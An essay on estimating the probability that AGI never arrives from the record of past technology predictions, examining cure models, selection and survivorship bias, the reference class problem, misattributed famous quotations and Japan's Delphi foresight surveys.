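# Selection effects in reference classes of predicted technologies, and the estimated chance that AGI never arrives

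## What a base rate of non-arrival is and how it enters an AGI forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people can. Forecasters disagree about when such a system will exist, and some doubt that it ever will. One way to estimate the chance that it never will is to count how many other technologies that people once predicted never arrived. If three in ten never arrived, the argument goes, then AGI also has roughly a three-in-ten chance of never arriving.

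The argument is that a certain share of predicted technologies never arrived, and AGI is a predicted technology, so the chance that AGI never arrives equals that share. The measured share can be wrong because someone had to choose which technologies to list and decide which had failed. AGI is a predicted technology, but it is also a software project, a scientific goal with decades of funding behind it, and a promise of sweeping social change, and each description invites comparison with a different set of past cases.

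### The basic terms

A reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new case. A base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, describes reference class forecasting as computing the probability of an event from how often similar events occurred in similar situations. Crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo warns that people often use the term "reference class forecasting" for loose analogies, although a proper reference class needs a larger sample and members that are especially similar to the new case.

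Permanent non-arrival means that a predicted technology is never realised, rather than realised late. This can happen because the laws of physics forbid it, nobody is willing to pay for it, a rival technology does the same job sooner and removes the reason to build it, or governments ban it permanently. An estimate of the chance that AGI is impossible therefore covers only part of the chance that AGI never arrives.

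Nobody can directly observe that a technology will never arrive. Someone who checks an old list of predictions in 2026 can see only which technologies have not arrived by then. The fraction missing, called the unrealised share (U), includes both technologies that will never arrive and those that will arrive later. The argument about AGI depends on the never share (π), which is the fraction of the class that will never arrive. U is at least as large as π, and it may be far larger for a list of recent predictions.

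The probability that AGI never arrives depends on how AGI is defined, because a more demanding definition is less likely ever to be met. Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined AGI as programs that match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no more than the human's cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at up to five times the cost of human labour. A system that did this at four times the cost of human labour would meet the panel's definition but be too expensive to meet Davidson's.

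### Why a forecast of a date needs a separate probability for "never"

Asking someone what year AGI will arrive assumes that it will. If they answer with a probability distribution over years, the probabilities must add up to 100%, so they have to assign any doubt that AGI will ever arrive to some year, often a very distant one. Their forecast then looks like an expectation of slow progress, even though part of it reflects the possibility that AGI never arrives.

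Medical statisticians faced the same difficulty decades ago. Ordinary survival analysis, the study of how long it takes until some event happens, assumes that every patient will eventually have the event, which is false when a treatment cures some of them. A "cure model" splits the population into people who will eventually have the event and people who never will, and gives only the first group a distribution of event times. *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors* (2024) expresses this formally by assigning the cured an infinite event time. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces cure models to the 1940s and notes their later use in credit scoring and engineering reliability.

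With technologies in place of patients and arrival in place of relapse, the formula is

P(arrived by t) = (1 − π) × G(t)

Here G(t) is the fraction of technologies that arrive by time t, among those that ever arrive. It starts near zero and rises to 1 as t grows. The factor 1 − π does not change with time, so the probability of arrival cannot exceed 1 − π at any horizon.

| Never share π | G(t) = 25% | G(t) = 50% | G(t) = 75% | G(t) = 100% |
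|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |

The table gives the probability of arrival by t for each pair of values. Changing π changes that probability by the same proportion at every t. Raising π from 20% to 30%, for example, cuts it by an eighth, from 8% to 7% where G is 10% and from 80% to 70% where G is 100%. Disagreement about π therefore matters much more to forecasts for the end of the century than to forecasts for next year.

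The cap also limits how much news about speed can change the forecast if that news affects only G. If AI research doubles its pace, G rises sooner but still stops at 1, so the forecast still stops at 1 − π. Evidence of fast progress usually bears on π as well, since a field that keeps overcoming obstacles is less likely to meet one it can never overcome. The formula does not require a forecaster who takes π from old technologies to keep it fixed when such evidence appears.

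Mudunkotuwa and colleagues give two cautions about the medical version of the model that also apply to technologies. First, the model describes proportions in a population and is poor at sorting individuals, so a never share of 20% does not identify which fifth of the technologies will never arrive. Second, when the event is death, nobody is literally immune, so "cured" means that the patient's risk has become negligible after long enough observation. "Never" should arguably be read in the same practical way for a technology, because no finite wait can rule out its invention in some later century.

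### What a published forecast leaves open

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from its panel in almost exactly the form of the equation. The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% probability, with a median year of 2047.

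Multiplying the experts' figures gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are products of medians from two separate questions, so no single expert necessarily holds them. AGI has even odds of arriving by 2050 only if we assume it will arrive this century. Without that assumption, the probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 or 2058 by linear interpolation between the experts' 2050 and 2065 figures. If the experts had put the chance of AGI this century below 50%, the overall probability would not have reached 50% in any year before 2100.

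The experts' remaining 20% includes the chance that AGI never arrives, the chance that it arrives after 2100, and the chance that it arrives but the panel cannot agree that it has. If we ignore the last possibility, the 20% could still be split in different ways. If all of it is "never", then π is 20% and every technology in the arriving group has arrived by 2100. If half of it is "never" and half is "after 2100", then π is 10%, G(2050) is about 44% instead of 50%, and G(2100) is about 89%. Both splits give a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and they match in every year in between, so we cannot tell from a forecast that stops at 2100 which one the forecaster believes.

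So the never share has to come from somewhere else. Davidson's report set it largely by intuition, with an initial weight of 10% to 20% on AGI being impossible. It could instead be estimated from the record of past predictions. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 exchange on the extropy-chat mailing list, one participant proposed collecting predictions of events that their predictors had called unlike anything before, finding what fraction came true, and recording how long the successes took. The fraction that came true would estimate 1 − π, provided one had waited long enough, and the waiting times would estimate G. A respondent objected that if no reference class is immediately obvious, one cannot make one up and call the result an outside view, meaning a forecast from the record of similar cases.

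That objection means that whoever does the counting has to defend the reference class, but it doesn't show that counting is useless. The defence can fail in two separate ways.

### Selection bias and survivorship bias

The cases on a list may differ systematically from those left off. Selection bias is the error that results when a case's chance of entering the sample depends on the thing being studied. Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which cases drop out because they failed.

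Suppose, as a simple example, that companies launch 100 investment funds. Sixty survive for twenty years with an average return of 7% a year, and the other 40 return 2% a year before closing. An analyst who uses a directory of current funds finds only the 60 survivors and reports 7%, but the average across all 100 is 5%. The directory's entries are accurate, but the analyst cannot calculate the 5% figure from them because the directory omits the 40 closed funds. A larger directory compiled in the same way would have the same fault, and its size would make the wrong figure look more reliable.

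Data on investment funds leave out the funds that failed, so the industry's performance looks better than it was. Lists of predicted technologies can be biased in either direction. A history of great inventions understates the rate of non-arrival because it leaves out the failures. A magazine feature on laughable past forecasts leaves out the predictions that came true, so it overstates the rate.

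### The reference class problem

Even a complete and honest list would leave what philosophers call the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only ten of them paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is counted as an attendee, a former Scout or a Canadian. Using the narrowest class doesn't solve the problem, because Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout there.

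Like Alfred, AGI belongs to several reference classes that give different rates. A sceptic who classes it with prophecies of a new world will report a success rate of zero, although the Industrial Revolution may be a counterexample. The rate looks excellent if AGI is classed with feats that experts once declared impossible, such as flying machines and the transmutation of elements, largely because people remember such declarations when they turn out to be wrong. A class such as "things that have never happened before" gives a rate of zero for every new invention, including those that later came into use, so it is useless for forecasting any of them.

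*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay on forecasting practice, accepts that a forecast should start from the rate of similar events, but asks which events are similar and who decides. This reference class problem remains even if the forecaster calls the result a degree of belief and makes no claim about frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect the main rivals to the frequentist view, on which a probability is a rate of occurrence in some class. These rivals include subjective probability. Many philosophers had treated the problem as a defect of the frequentist view.

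Insurers can manage the problem of choosing a reference class because they make thousands of forecasts. When two ways of grouping customers give different death rates, an insurer can compare both with the deaths that follow and drop the less accurate one. An AGI forecaster can't run this check, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. The forecaster can still state the class, explain why its members resemble AGI in the respects that affect arrival, and show how much the estimate changes under another reasonable class.

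### Four choices that set the number

People who agree to compare AGI with "predicted technologies" can still get very different never shares, meaning the share of those technologies that never arrive. Suppose someone compiles a list of twenty predicted technologies and finds that twelve exist and eight do not. They report a never share of 40% and conclude that the probability of AGI ever arriving is at most 60%. The 40% figure depends on four decisions, each of which could have raised or lowered it.

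The base rate of non-arrival depends partly on which predictions are on the list. Suppose 8 of 20 listed technologies never arrived, a rate of 40%. If the compiler overlooked ten fulfilled predictions because the products are now too ordinary to notice, the rate falls to 8 in 30, or 27%. If the compiler instead overlooked ten failures that left no trace, it rises to 18 in 30, or 60%.

Someone then has to decide what each predicted technology was meant to be. Whether a "household robot" has arrived depends on whether the phrase meant a mechanical servant or a robotic vacuum cleaner is enough. On a list this short, each such decision can change the non-arrival share by five percentage points.

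The rule for what counts as arrival matters at least as much. If two of the twelve successes exist only as prototypes, a strict scorer counts them as failures and gets a non-arrival rate of 50%. If three of the eight failures have instead found some narrow use, a lenient scorer counts them as arrivals and gets 25%.

Finally, the base rate depends on when the compiler starts counting "not yet" as "never". If three of the eight missing technologies arrive over the next forty years, the true share of failures was at most 5 in 20, or 25%, and the compiler counted those three as failures too soon. A cautious scorer might make the opposite mistake by setting aside six of the eight as undecided and reporting 2 failures in 14, or 14%. If four of those six never arrive, the true share is 6 in 20, or 30%.

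Across these scorings, the share of predicted technologies counted as never arriving ranges from 14% to 60%. The highest probability the forecast can give to AGI ever arriving therefore falls from 86% to 40%, without any new information about AI.

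## How memory and anecdote choose which predictions are counted

The easiest way to build a reference class of predicted technologies is to list the ones that come to mind, such as flying cars, jet packs and a colony on Mars, along with successes like the aeroplane, the telephone and the computer. A recalled list is one that someone assembles this way, from memory, anecdotes or older collections, once the outcomes are clear. Even if the compiler is honest, the outcome affects whether a prediction gets counted, because people remember predictions partly because of how they turned out.

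### Why the bias can run either way

A failed prediction stays famous if it gave people a memorable image. In the 1950s and 1960s, popular science magazines drew commuters flying to the office by jet pack and landing on the roof, according to Quartz's list of twenty failed predictions. Commuters can easily see that this never happened. Flying cars are even harder to forget because each generation of engineers promises them again. Quartz reports that people predicted their imminent arrival in the 1940s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s, and repeatedly through the 2010s.

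People tend to forget that everyday technologies were once predictions. People once imagined telephones that would show the caller's face, but those who now make video calls seldom think of them as a forecast that came true. Similarly, Eliezer Yudkowsky mentions in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* the old complaint that people stop calling something AI as soon as a machine can do it. If people remember failed predictions better than fulfilled ones, a list made from memory overstates the share of predicted technologies that never arrive.

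Repeated predictions also inflate the share of failures, even when a compiler works from archives. Suppose people predict ten technologies. Eight arrive within a decade, and nobody predicts them again. The other two never arrive, and somebody predicts each of them once a decade for five decades. A compiler who counts predictions finds ten failures among 18, or 56%, although only two of the ten technologies failed to arrive.

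Other failures are completely forgotten. An engineer proposes a device, a trade journal prints a paragraph about it, the money runs out, and the device never gets a name that a later compiler could look up. Examples are hard to give because any failure that comes to mind has not been forgotten. But people who predict successfully get credit for decades, as Arthur C. Clarke still does for his 1945 article on communications satellites. A compiler who draws on material like this will find too few failures and understate the share of predicted technologies that never arrive.

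### Availability and hindsight

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) ran experiments with 877 participants and found that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This habit is useful because ease of recall usually tracks real frequency, but other things affect recall too.

Famous examples are easier to recall, which can make them seem more numerous than they are. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Participants who tried to write down the names recalled on average 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Other participants judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. They had heard the complete list minutes earlier and had been given no reason to favour either group,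 whereas someone recalling a century of technology forecasts has heard only a fraction of them, mostly from people who repeated them to make a point.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. The standard historical example is Richard Nixon's visit to China. *Postdiction* describes how researchers compared people's memories of their predictions with the predictions they had actually made, and found that people overestimated how well they had predicted the thaw between the two countries. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a more recent experiment, in which participants gave the actual outcome an average probability of 61% when judging in hindsight and 50% when judging in foresight. Those who judged in hindsight first gave it 59%, then 49% when asked for a foresight judgement,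 so they could set the outcome aside when asked to.

Hindsight bias can make a fulfilled prediction look too obvious to be worth listing. But a shift of eleven points is hardly enough to make a bold forecast seem obvious, so this bias probably matters less than fame does.

Memory can also hide failed predictions. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* recorded participants' expectations and asked them to recall those expectations after learning the outcome. Their recollections shifted 7.2 points towards the outcome on the study's scale. A historian who asks retired engineers what they used to expect will therefore hear of fewer failed expectations than the engineers had. However, the same participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning it, the reverse of the usual finding, so hindsight may not always distort judgement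 in the same direction.

None of these experiments used technology forecasts. They make it likely that recalled lists are biased, but they can't show how large the bias is in any particular list.

### The retention ratio

A single number, the retention ratio r, describes the selection bias in a list of predictions. It is the chance that a failed prediction gets onto the list divided by the chance that a fulfilled one does. If r is 1, the outcome doesn't affect whether a prediction is listed. If r is 4, a failed prediction is four times as likely as a fulfilled one to be listed.

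Suppose people have made N predictions and a fraction π of them will never come true. Let s be the chance that a fulfilled prediction reaches the list, so that a failed one has a chance of rs. The list will then contain about Nπrs failures and N(1 − π)s successes. Dividing the failures by the total gives the failure share that the list shows, q. Both N and s cancel:

q = πr / (πr + 1 − π)

The odds of failure on the list are the true odds multiplied by r. If π is 20%, the true odds are 1 to 4. An r of 4 makes the odds on the list even, so 50% of its entries are failures, while an r of 1/4 makes them 1 to 16, or about 6% failures. Two honest compilers could therefore start from the same history and report failure rates that differ by a factor of about eight.

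In the names experiment, r can be calculated directly, with fame in place of failure. Participants recalled 65% of the famous names and 42% of the others, so r was about 1.5. Famous people made up 49% of the names participants heard and 59% of those they recalled.

A forecaster usually has the opposite problem, which is to get from the list back to the truth. Solving for π gives

π = q / (q + r(1 − q))

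| Failure share on the list (q) | r = 1/4 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| 40% | 73% | 57% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 60% | 86% | 75% | 60% | 43% | 27% |

For each combination, the table gives the true share of predicted technologies that never arrive, assuming that those still missing never will. A list on which 8 of 20 technologies failed is compatible with a true share of 14% if its compiler favored spectacular failures, and with 73% if the compiler favored successful predictions.

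The correction is easy if r is known, but no one knows it. Measuring r requires knowing what fraction of all failures reached the list, and therefore how many did not. The list gives only q, and one equation can't determine both r and π.

A compiler can sometimes measure r within a smaller population. Suppose an old document contains 100 predictions, of which 70 came true and 30 failed, and a recalled list includes seven of the successes and six of the failures. The list includes 10% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so r is 2. If it had included nine successes and five failures, r would be only 1.3, so numbers this small give a poor estimate. Anyone who has a document written before the outcomes can also count its failures directly and doesn't need the recalled list.

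Bounds on r are easier to establish. If a compiler can show that a list contains every fulfilled prediction from some population, then failures can't have had a better chance of inclusion than successes, so r is at most 1 and the true never share is at least as high as the list's. If the list contains every failure, r is at least 1 and the true share is no higher than the list's. A list of all successes is probably easier to compile, since products on sale are easier to find than abandoned proposals. Without either kind of list, a forecaster can choose a range for r and calculate the resulting range for the never share. Someone who sees 40% failures and thinks that r lies between 1/2 and 4 can conclude only that the never share is between 14% and 57%.

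Comparing two recalled lists can give an estimate of how many predictions both missed, but only if the lists were compiled independently. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, by trapping twice and counting the animals caught both times. If two lists of 20 predictions have ten in common, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 10, or 40 predictions. The lists contain 30 different predictions between them, so an estimated ten are missing from both. If the second compiler copied from the first, the copying increases the overlap, and the number of missing predictions could be far higher than ten.

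### Technologies declared impossible

Some collections contain only technologies that an expert dismissed shortly before they arrived. These collections are popular with people who expect AGI because, if experts were wrong about aeroplanes and atomic energy, they may be wrong about AGI too.

Every technology in such a collection exists, because otherwise the denial would not be embarrassing. In the formula, technologies that never arrived have no chance of being listed, so r and q are both 0 whatever the value of π. Nor can we use the collection to estimate how often denials fail, because it leaves out correct ones, such as physicists' long-standing denial that anyone can build a perpetual motion machine.

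Of Quartz's twenty entries, nine concern people who dismissed or badly underrated something that later succeeded, including the telephone, the aeroplane, television and the car. Four concern things that enthusiasts promised and that have not arrived as promised: personal jet packs, people on Mars, fully self-driving cars and flying cars. The non-arrival rate would be 100% in a reference class made up of the four and zero in one made up of the nine. Quartz chose the entries to illustrate how intelligent people come to be confidently wrong, so neither rate measures how often predicted technologies fail to arrive.

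### Rutherford, Fermi and Wright

The philosopher Toby Ord uses such cases carefully in *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival. Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called the idea of harnessing atomic energy "moonshine" in 1933, and the next morning the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi told Szilard in 1939 that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and four years later he was overseeing one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. Ord concludes that when eminent scientists dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but their record isn't good enough to bet our lives on.

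Yudkowsky uses the same three men for a slightly different argument. He holds that important technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the people who are about to build them. He grants that many who said "decades" were right, but argues that not knowing how to build something feels the same whether it is fifty years off or two, so the feeling tells us little about the date. To support this, he needs only some cases where the technology was near and some where it was far off. But "very often" is a claim about frequency, and whether his cases support it depends on how he found them.

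Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with most of what both men conclude but thinks that their examples carry less weight than they suggest. Part of the reply concerns the details, many of which come from Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's dismissal irritated Szilard into looking for a way to do it, so the timing is less of a coincidence than it sounds. Rutherford may even have been hiding what he saw as a possible weapon. When someone asked Fermi what "remote possibility" meant, he said ten per cent, and things with a ten per cent chance do happen one time in ten. (Yudkowsky reports what seems to be the same estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, which sounds much worse.)

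The evidence for Wright's forecast is a speech he gave in Paris in 1908 about a remark he said he had made to his brother seven years earlier. Aird suggests that Wright might have invented the remark, misremembered it, or made it in a moment of frustration. Ordinary hindsight bias is a poor explanation for a false memory here, since it should have made Wright remember being more hopeful than he was. But an inventor giving a speech has a reason to make his achievement sound unexpected.

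Aird's more important objection is that the stories may not be representative, even if they are all accurate. He argues that people went looking for expert blunders and found about four good examples, which would be almost equally likely whether experts' technology forecasts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

Suppose, for illustration, that experts have made 1,000 confident denials. If 1% of them were wrong, there would be about ten blunders, and the chance of there being at least four would be about 99%. If 99% were wrong, there would almost certainly be at least four. Finding four blunders therefore barely helps to tell the two hypotheses apart. Drawing four denials at random and finding all four wrong would settle the question, because the probability of that result is about one in 100 million if 1% were wrong and 96% if 99% were.

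Aird also noticed that Ord, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stuart Russell all drew on the same small set of cases. They probably influenced one another. The overlap could also mean that clear examples are hard to find, although Aird calls this speculation and did not look for others.

Several commenters replied to Aird. One argued that the Rutherford story is more alarming if his denial provoked the discovery, since he could hardly have foreseen that. Another said that if experts say "remote" when they mean ten per cent, the public gets the wrong impression anyway, and people still can't learn from experts whether a technology is close. A third doubted that these cases are any shakier than the average expert prediction of the twentieth century, and thought that a critic can always find a reason not to count a failed forecast as serious. This last objection seems right about the details of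 the stories, but it doesn't address the argument about how they were found.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that hand-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been only 100 important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took nearly the whole world by surprise. The share could be higher, because some of the other 98 may have been surprises too. A forecaster who thinks AGI belongs in that class should therefore give at least a 2% chance to a similar surprise. Aird accepted the point and noted that Ord and Yudkowsky mostly care about important technologies.

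Kokotajlo's argument works because it supplies the denominator that the anecdotes lack. The list of important technologies has to be chosen without looking at which ones were surprising, and Kokotajlo admits to having no principled way of judging importance. If the list grows from 100 technologies to 400, the minimum falls to 0.5%. This is a minimum for surprise and has no bearing on the chance that a technology never arrives, since every technology on such a list exists.

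Another commenter pointed out that people can learn a lot from very small samples. Someone with no idea what a sweet weighs learns a great deal from weighing one, if it was taken at random from the packet. They would learn much less about the average if they had searched the packet for the heaviest.

### Famous predictions that nobody made

Lists of predictions recalled from memory include some that nobody ever made. In 2005 the journalist Kevin Maney, who had written a biography of IBM's longtime head Thomas Watson, checked about half a dozen of the technology industry's favourite quotations. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that only one was genuine.

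The best-known example is Watson's supposed remark in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers. *Our Daily Bleg*, by the quotation scholar Shapiro, reproduces IBM's explanation that somebody garbled a speech from 1953. In that speech, Watson's son, Thomas Watson Jr., told shareholders that IBM had taken the plans for one model, the 701, to about 20 potential customers, expecting five orders, and came back with 18. So the original remark was about demand for a single model exceeding expectations. The earliest version Shapiro could find was in a 1981 book of mistaken predictions, but in 1965 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had attributed a similar estimate for the American market to IBM's boss.

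The same 1981 book also helped launch the story that the head of the US Patent Office wanted to close it in 1899 because "everything that can be invented has been invented." *A Patently False Patent Myth* (Sass, 1989) traced the line back from a series of 1985 advertisements. The advertiser referred Sass to a 1984 anthology, *The Experts Speak*, which cited the 1981 book. That book gave no source. The commissioner, Charles Duell, had used his 1899 report to ask Congress to improve the patent system, and the report described patents rising by about 3,000 in a year. According to *Everything that can be invented has been invented* (Popik), Duell predicted in 1902 that the new century would make all earlier inventions look insignificant.

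The legend is older than Duell's time in office. In *Anecdote Origin*, O'Toole (2023) found a version in an 1883 journal in which an unnamed patent examiner gives up on invention and resigns to paint portraits. Over the following century, people retelling the story made the examiner a commissioner and added a name, a date and a quotation.

Shortening a genuine quotation can make it look like a blunder. Many lists give *Popular Mechanics*' 1949 forecast as "Computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons." The University of Cape Town's *I think there is a world market for maybe five computers* gives a longer version, which compares this weight with the 30 tons of ENIAC, an early electronic computer. The magazine was predicting a twentyfold reduction, and computers did get lighter.

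Nearly all the misattributed quotations in these lists are failed predictions, because people invent or sharpen quotations to illustrate a blunder. Suppose somebody collects 20 expert denials and finds that ten were wrong, but five of those ten were invented. Removing the five cuts the error rate from 50% to 33%. Anyone who uses such a list to argue that doubts about AGI deserve little weight will set the chance that AGI never arrives too low.

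The Watson line is false, but some early experts did underestimate the computer market. IBM expected to sell 50 of its model 650 and produced nearly 2,000, according to the Computer History Museum. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) quotes a 1969 lecture in which a colleague of Douglas Hartree, a British computing pioneer, said that Hartree thought around 1951 that three machines would do all the calculations the country would ever need. Hartree used to tell the story against himself. These examples are better evidence than the Watson line because readers can check them, and the IBM example also shows the size of the error. But these forecasts drew attention because they were wrong, so replacing a false anecdote with a true one leaves r as high as before.

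### Signs of a recalled list

The clearest sign that a list of predictions was drawn from memory or anecdote is that every entry turned out the same way. A list not filtered by outcome would include some dull successes and some cases that are hard to score. If nearly every forecaster is a company chairman or a great physicist, fame has probably also influenced the selection, as it did for the people who listened to 39 names.

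A list's sources often show how it was compiled. An entry that can be traced only to an anthology or another list has no known connection with the person it names. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared entries. *William O'Connell's favorite quotes* and the Hebrew University's *Calibrated Forecasts* give the same five computing quotations in the same order, and both misspell Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment, as "Olson". They amount to one source, so a compiler who treats them as two counts the same quotations twice.

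Details also change when people repeat a story without looking it up. At the sixth World Wide Web conference, the engineer Robert Metcalfe drank a blended copy of his failed prediction that the internet would collapse. Quartz dates this to 1997, and Scientific American's *Use It Better* dates it to 1999. *Use It Better* also presents the Watson line as fact, a few paragraphs before warning that there is no evidence Bill Gates made the similar remark about computer memory attributed to him.

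A list can pass all these tests and still be drawn from memory. The deciding test is whether the compiler can state which documents they searched, what rule they used to select predictions, and how many qualifying predictions they left out.

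## Using lists written before the outcome was known

An advance list is a list of predictions written down before anyone knew how they would turn out. Examples are a 1964 newspaper article about life in 2014 and *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. The writer may have had poor judgement, but could not have left out a prediction because it later failed, or included one because its failure became famous. If a compiler counts every prediction in the document, a failed prediction is as likely to be counted as a successful one. The retention ratio r is then 1, and the failure share needs no correction.

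That is true only of the predictions in the document. Its writer chose them from the many being discussed at the time, and probably preferred those with good prospects. Suppose people in 1970 were discussing 100 promising technologies, of which 10 would never arrive, and 100 doubtful ones, of which 60 would never arrive. Overall, 70 of the 200, or 35%, would never arrive. A committee lists 80 of the promising technologies and 20 of the doubtful ones, but can't tell which within each group will fail. Its list of 100 will contain about 8 + 12 = 20 failures, or 20%. Although the committee knew none of the outcomes, a technology that would never arrive was only about 0.46 times as likely to be listed as one that would, so r is about 0.46 when measured against everything under discussion.

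The right figure depends on what a forecaster knows about the technology. The 20% applies if they know only that a similar committee would list it today, and the 35% applies if it was picked at random from everything under discussion. If they also know which group it belongs to, they should use 10% for a promising technology and 60% for a doubtful one.

### How to build one

The compiler first needs to choose the document by a rule that doesn't depend on how its predictions turned out. H. G. Wells published *Anticipations* in 1901, so hindsight can't have shaped its contents. About 80% of its dozens of predictions were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*. But that figure comes from a 2007 magazine article about Wells's "remarkable forecasts", and an editor would be less likely to publish one about a 1901 book that got nearly everything wrong.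 The outcome has therefore influenced the choice of book instead of the choice of single predictions. A safer rule would be to take every 1960s book with "the year 2000" in its title from a national library's catalogue.

The compiler then extracts every prediction that meets a written definition. When writing it, the compiler must decide whether to include statements that something "may" happen, predictions about society, and predictions that something will never exist. Without this definition, hindsight can still bias the selection, because a vague sentence looks more like a prediction when it resembles something now on sale. Two people who extract predictions separately and compare results can at least see how much the selection depends on the reader.

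The compiler then merges entries that describe the same technology, and records every omitted entry and the reason for omitting it. Others can use this record to work out how much the omissions could have changed the result.

### Topics chosen by committees

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. In a Delphi survey, organisers ask experts the same questions in two or more rounds and show them a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The Japanese surveys look about thirty years ahead and ask when, if ever, each of several hundred developments will happen. The first had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149, as Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* The surveys make an attractive reference class because their topic lists are long and cover most of technology, and because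 they continued regardless of what happened to earlier topics.

One group of experts chooses the survey topics and another answers the questions. For the sixth survey, a steering committee of 14 experts decided on 14 fields, and a panel of about five to ten people in each field picked topics they expected to be realised within thirty years. Yoda (2012), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, adds that the panel members selected who would receive the questionnaire. More than 170 experts decided on the 858 topics of the eighth survey, according to NISTEP, the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth. For the eleventh survey, 74 experts chose 702 topics, which NISTEP defined as technologies whose realisation by 2050 is *kitai sareru*, a Japanese phrase that can mean either "expected" or "hoped for".

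A panel looking thirty years ahead will mostly leave out technologies that its members consider impossible or centuries away. It will also leave out those that seem trivial, and Yokoo found that topics rated low in importance generally arrived less often, with some exceptions in information technology. Both omissions make the non-arrival rate on the list lower than the rate among all the technologies that people were predicting.

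Specialists on the panels also have an incentive to list work that a ministry might pay for. Japan began the surveys to form a shared view of research priorities, and they indirectly affected how it allocated research funds, according to Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*. A paper from Japan's Cabinet Office still credits them with helping the state to identify strategically important technologies. Listing a topic can also affect whether it is realised. Cuhls describes how ministries used the survey results in 1972 to signal to companies that they should bet on the fax machine. Officials can also withdraw support from a topic after reading the results, and the topic then fails because of the survey. For this reason, Cuhls thinks that counting realised topics is the wrong way to judge the surveys.

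These effects are probably modest for most topics. Yoda interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese foresight exercises and found that they did not think the exercises had much influence on policy. The experts had no need to defend the exercises, so their view deserves some weight against the more enthusiastic accounts by the people who ran them.

Some features of the surveys raise the failure rate instead. Yokoo notes that the panels sometimes listed incompatible technologies as alternatives, so if one succeeded, others had to fail. Experts blamed a rival technology for about 30% of the failures in the fourth and fifth surveys. Other topics were hardly technologies. One failed topic in the fourth survey predicted that Japan would spend about 1% of the construction cost of public buildings on their appearance, and one in the fifth predicted the founding of an educational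 organisation for earth science. A compiler who wants a base rate for technologies should remove such topics, including those that came true, before looking at the scores.

The surveys also show why the record of omissions matters. According to Yoda, experts who checked the first four surveys in 2004 evaluated 616, 641, 748 and 933 topics. The surveys originally contained 644, 656, 800 and 1,071, so the evaluation left out 4% of the topics in the first survey and 13% of those in the fourth. Experts judged about 34% of the 933 topics from the fourth survey to be unrealised. If all 138 missing topics had been realised, the unrealised share would be about 30%, and if none had, a little over 42%. The omissions may have had nothing to do with the outcomes, but a forecaster needs to know the reasons for them to rule out either extreme.

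### Authors chosen for their fame

A compiler can also start from people instead of documents. In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Karnofsky, who commissioned the study and co-ran Open Philanthropy, explains the choice in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it. He remembered the phrase "Big Three" and looked up who they were. He searched briefly for their predictions before settling on them, but says he did not look up other authors' predictions and then reject those authors.

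Arb excluded the three authors' fiction, so the study scored them on work that had not made them famous. Arb collected 475 books, essays and interviews, about 33% of their nonfiction, and searched them for predictions using pattern-matching and manual reading. It dropped predictions unrelated to technology.

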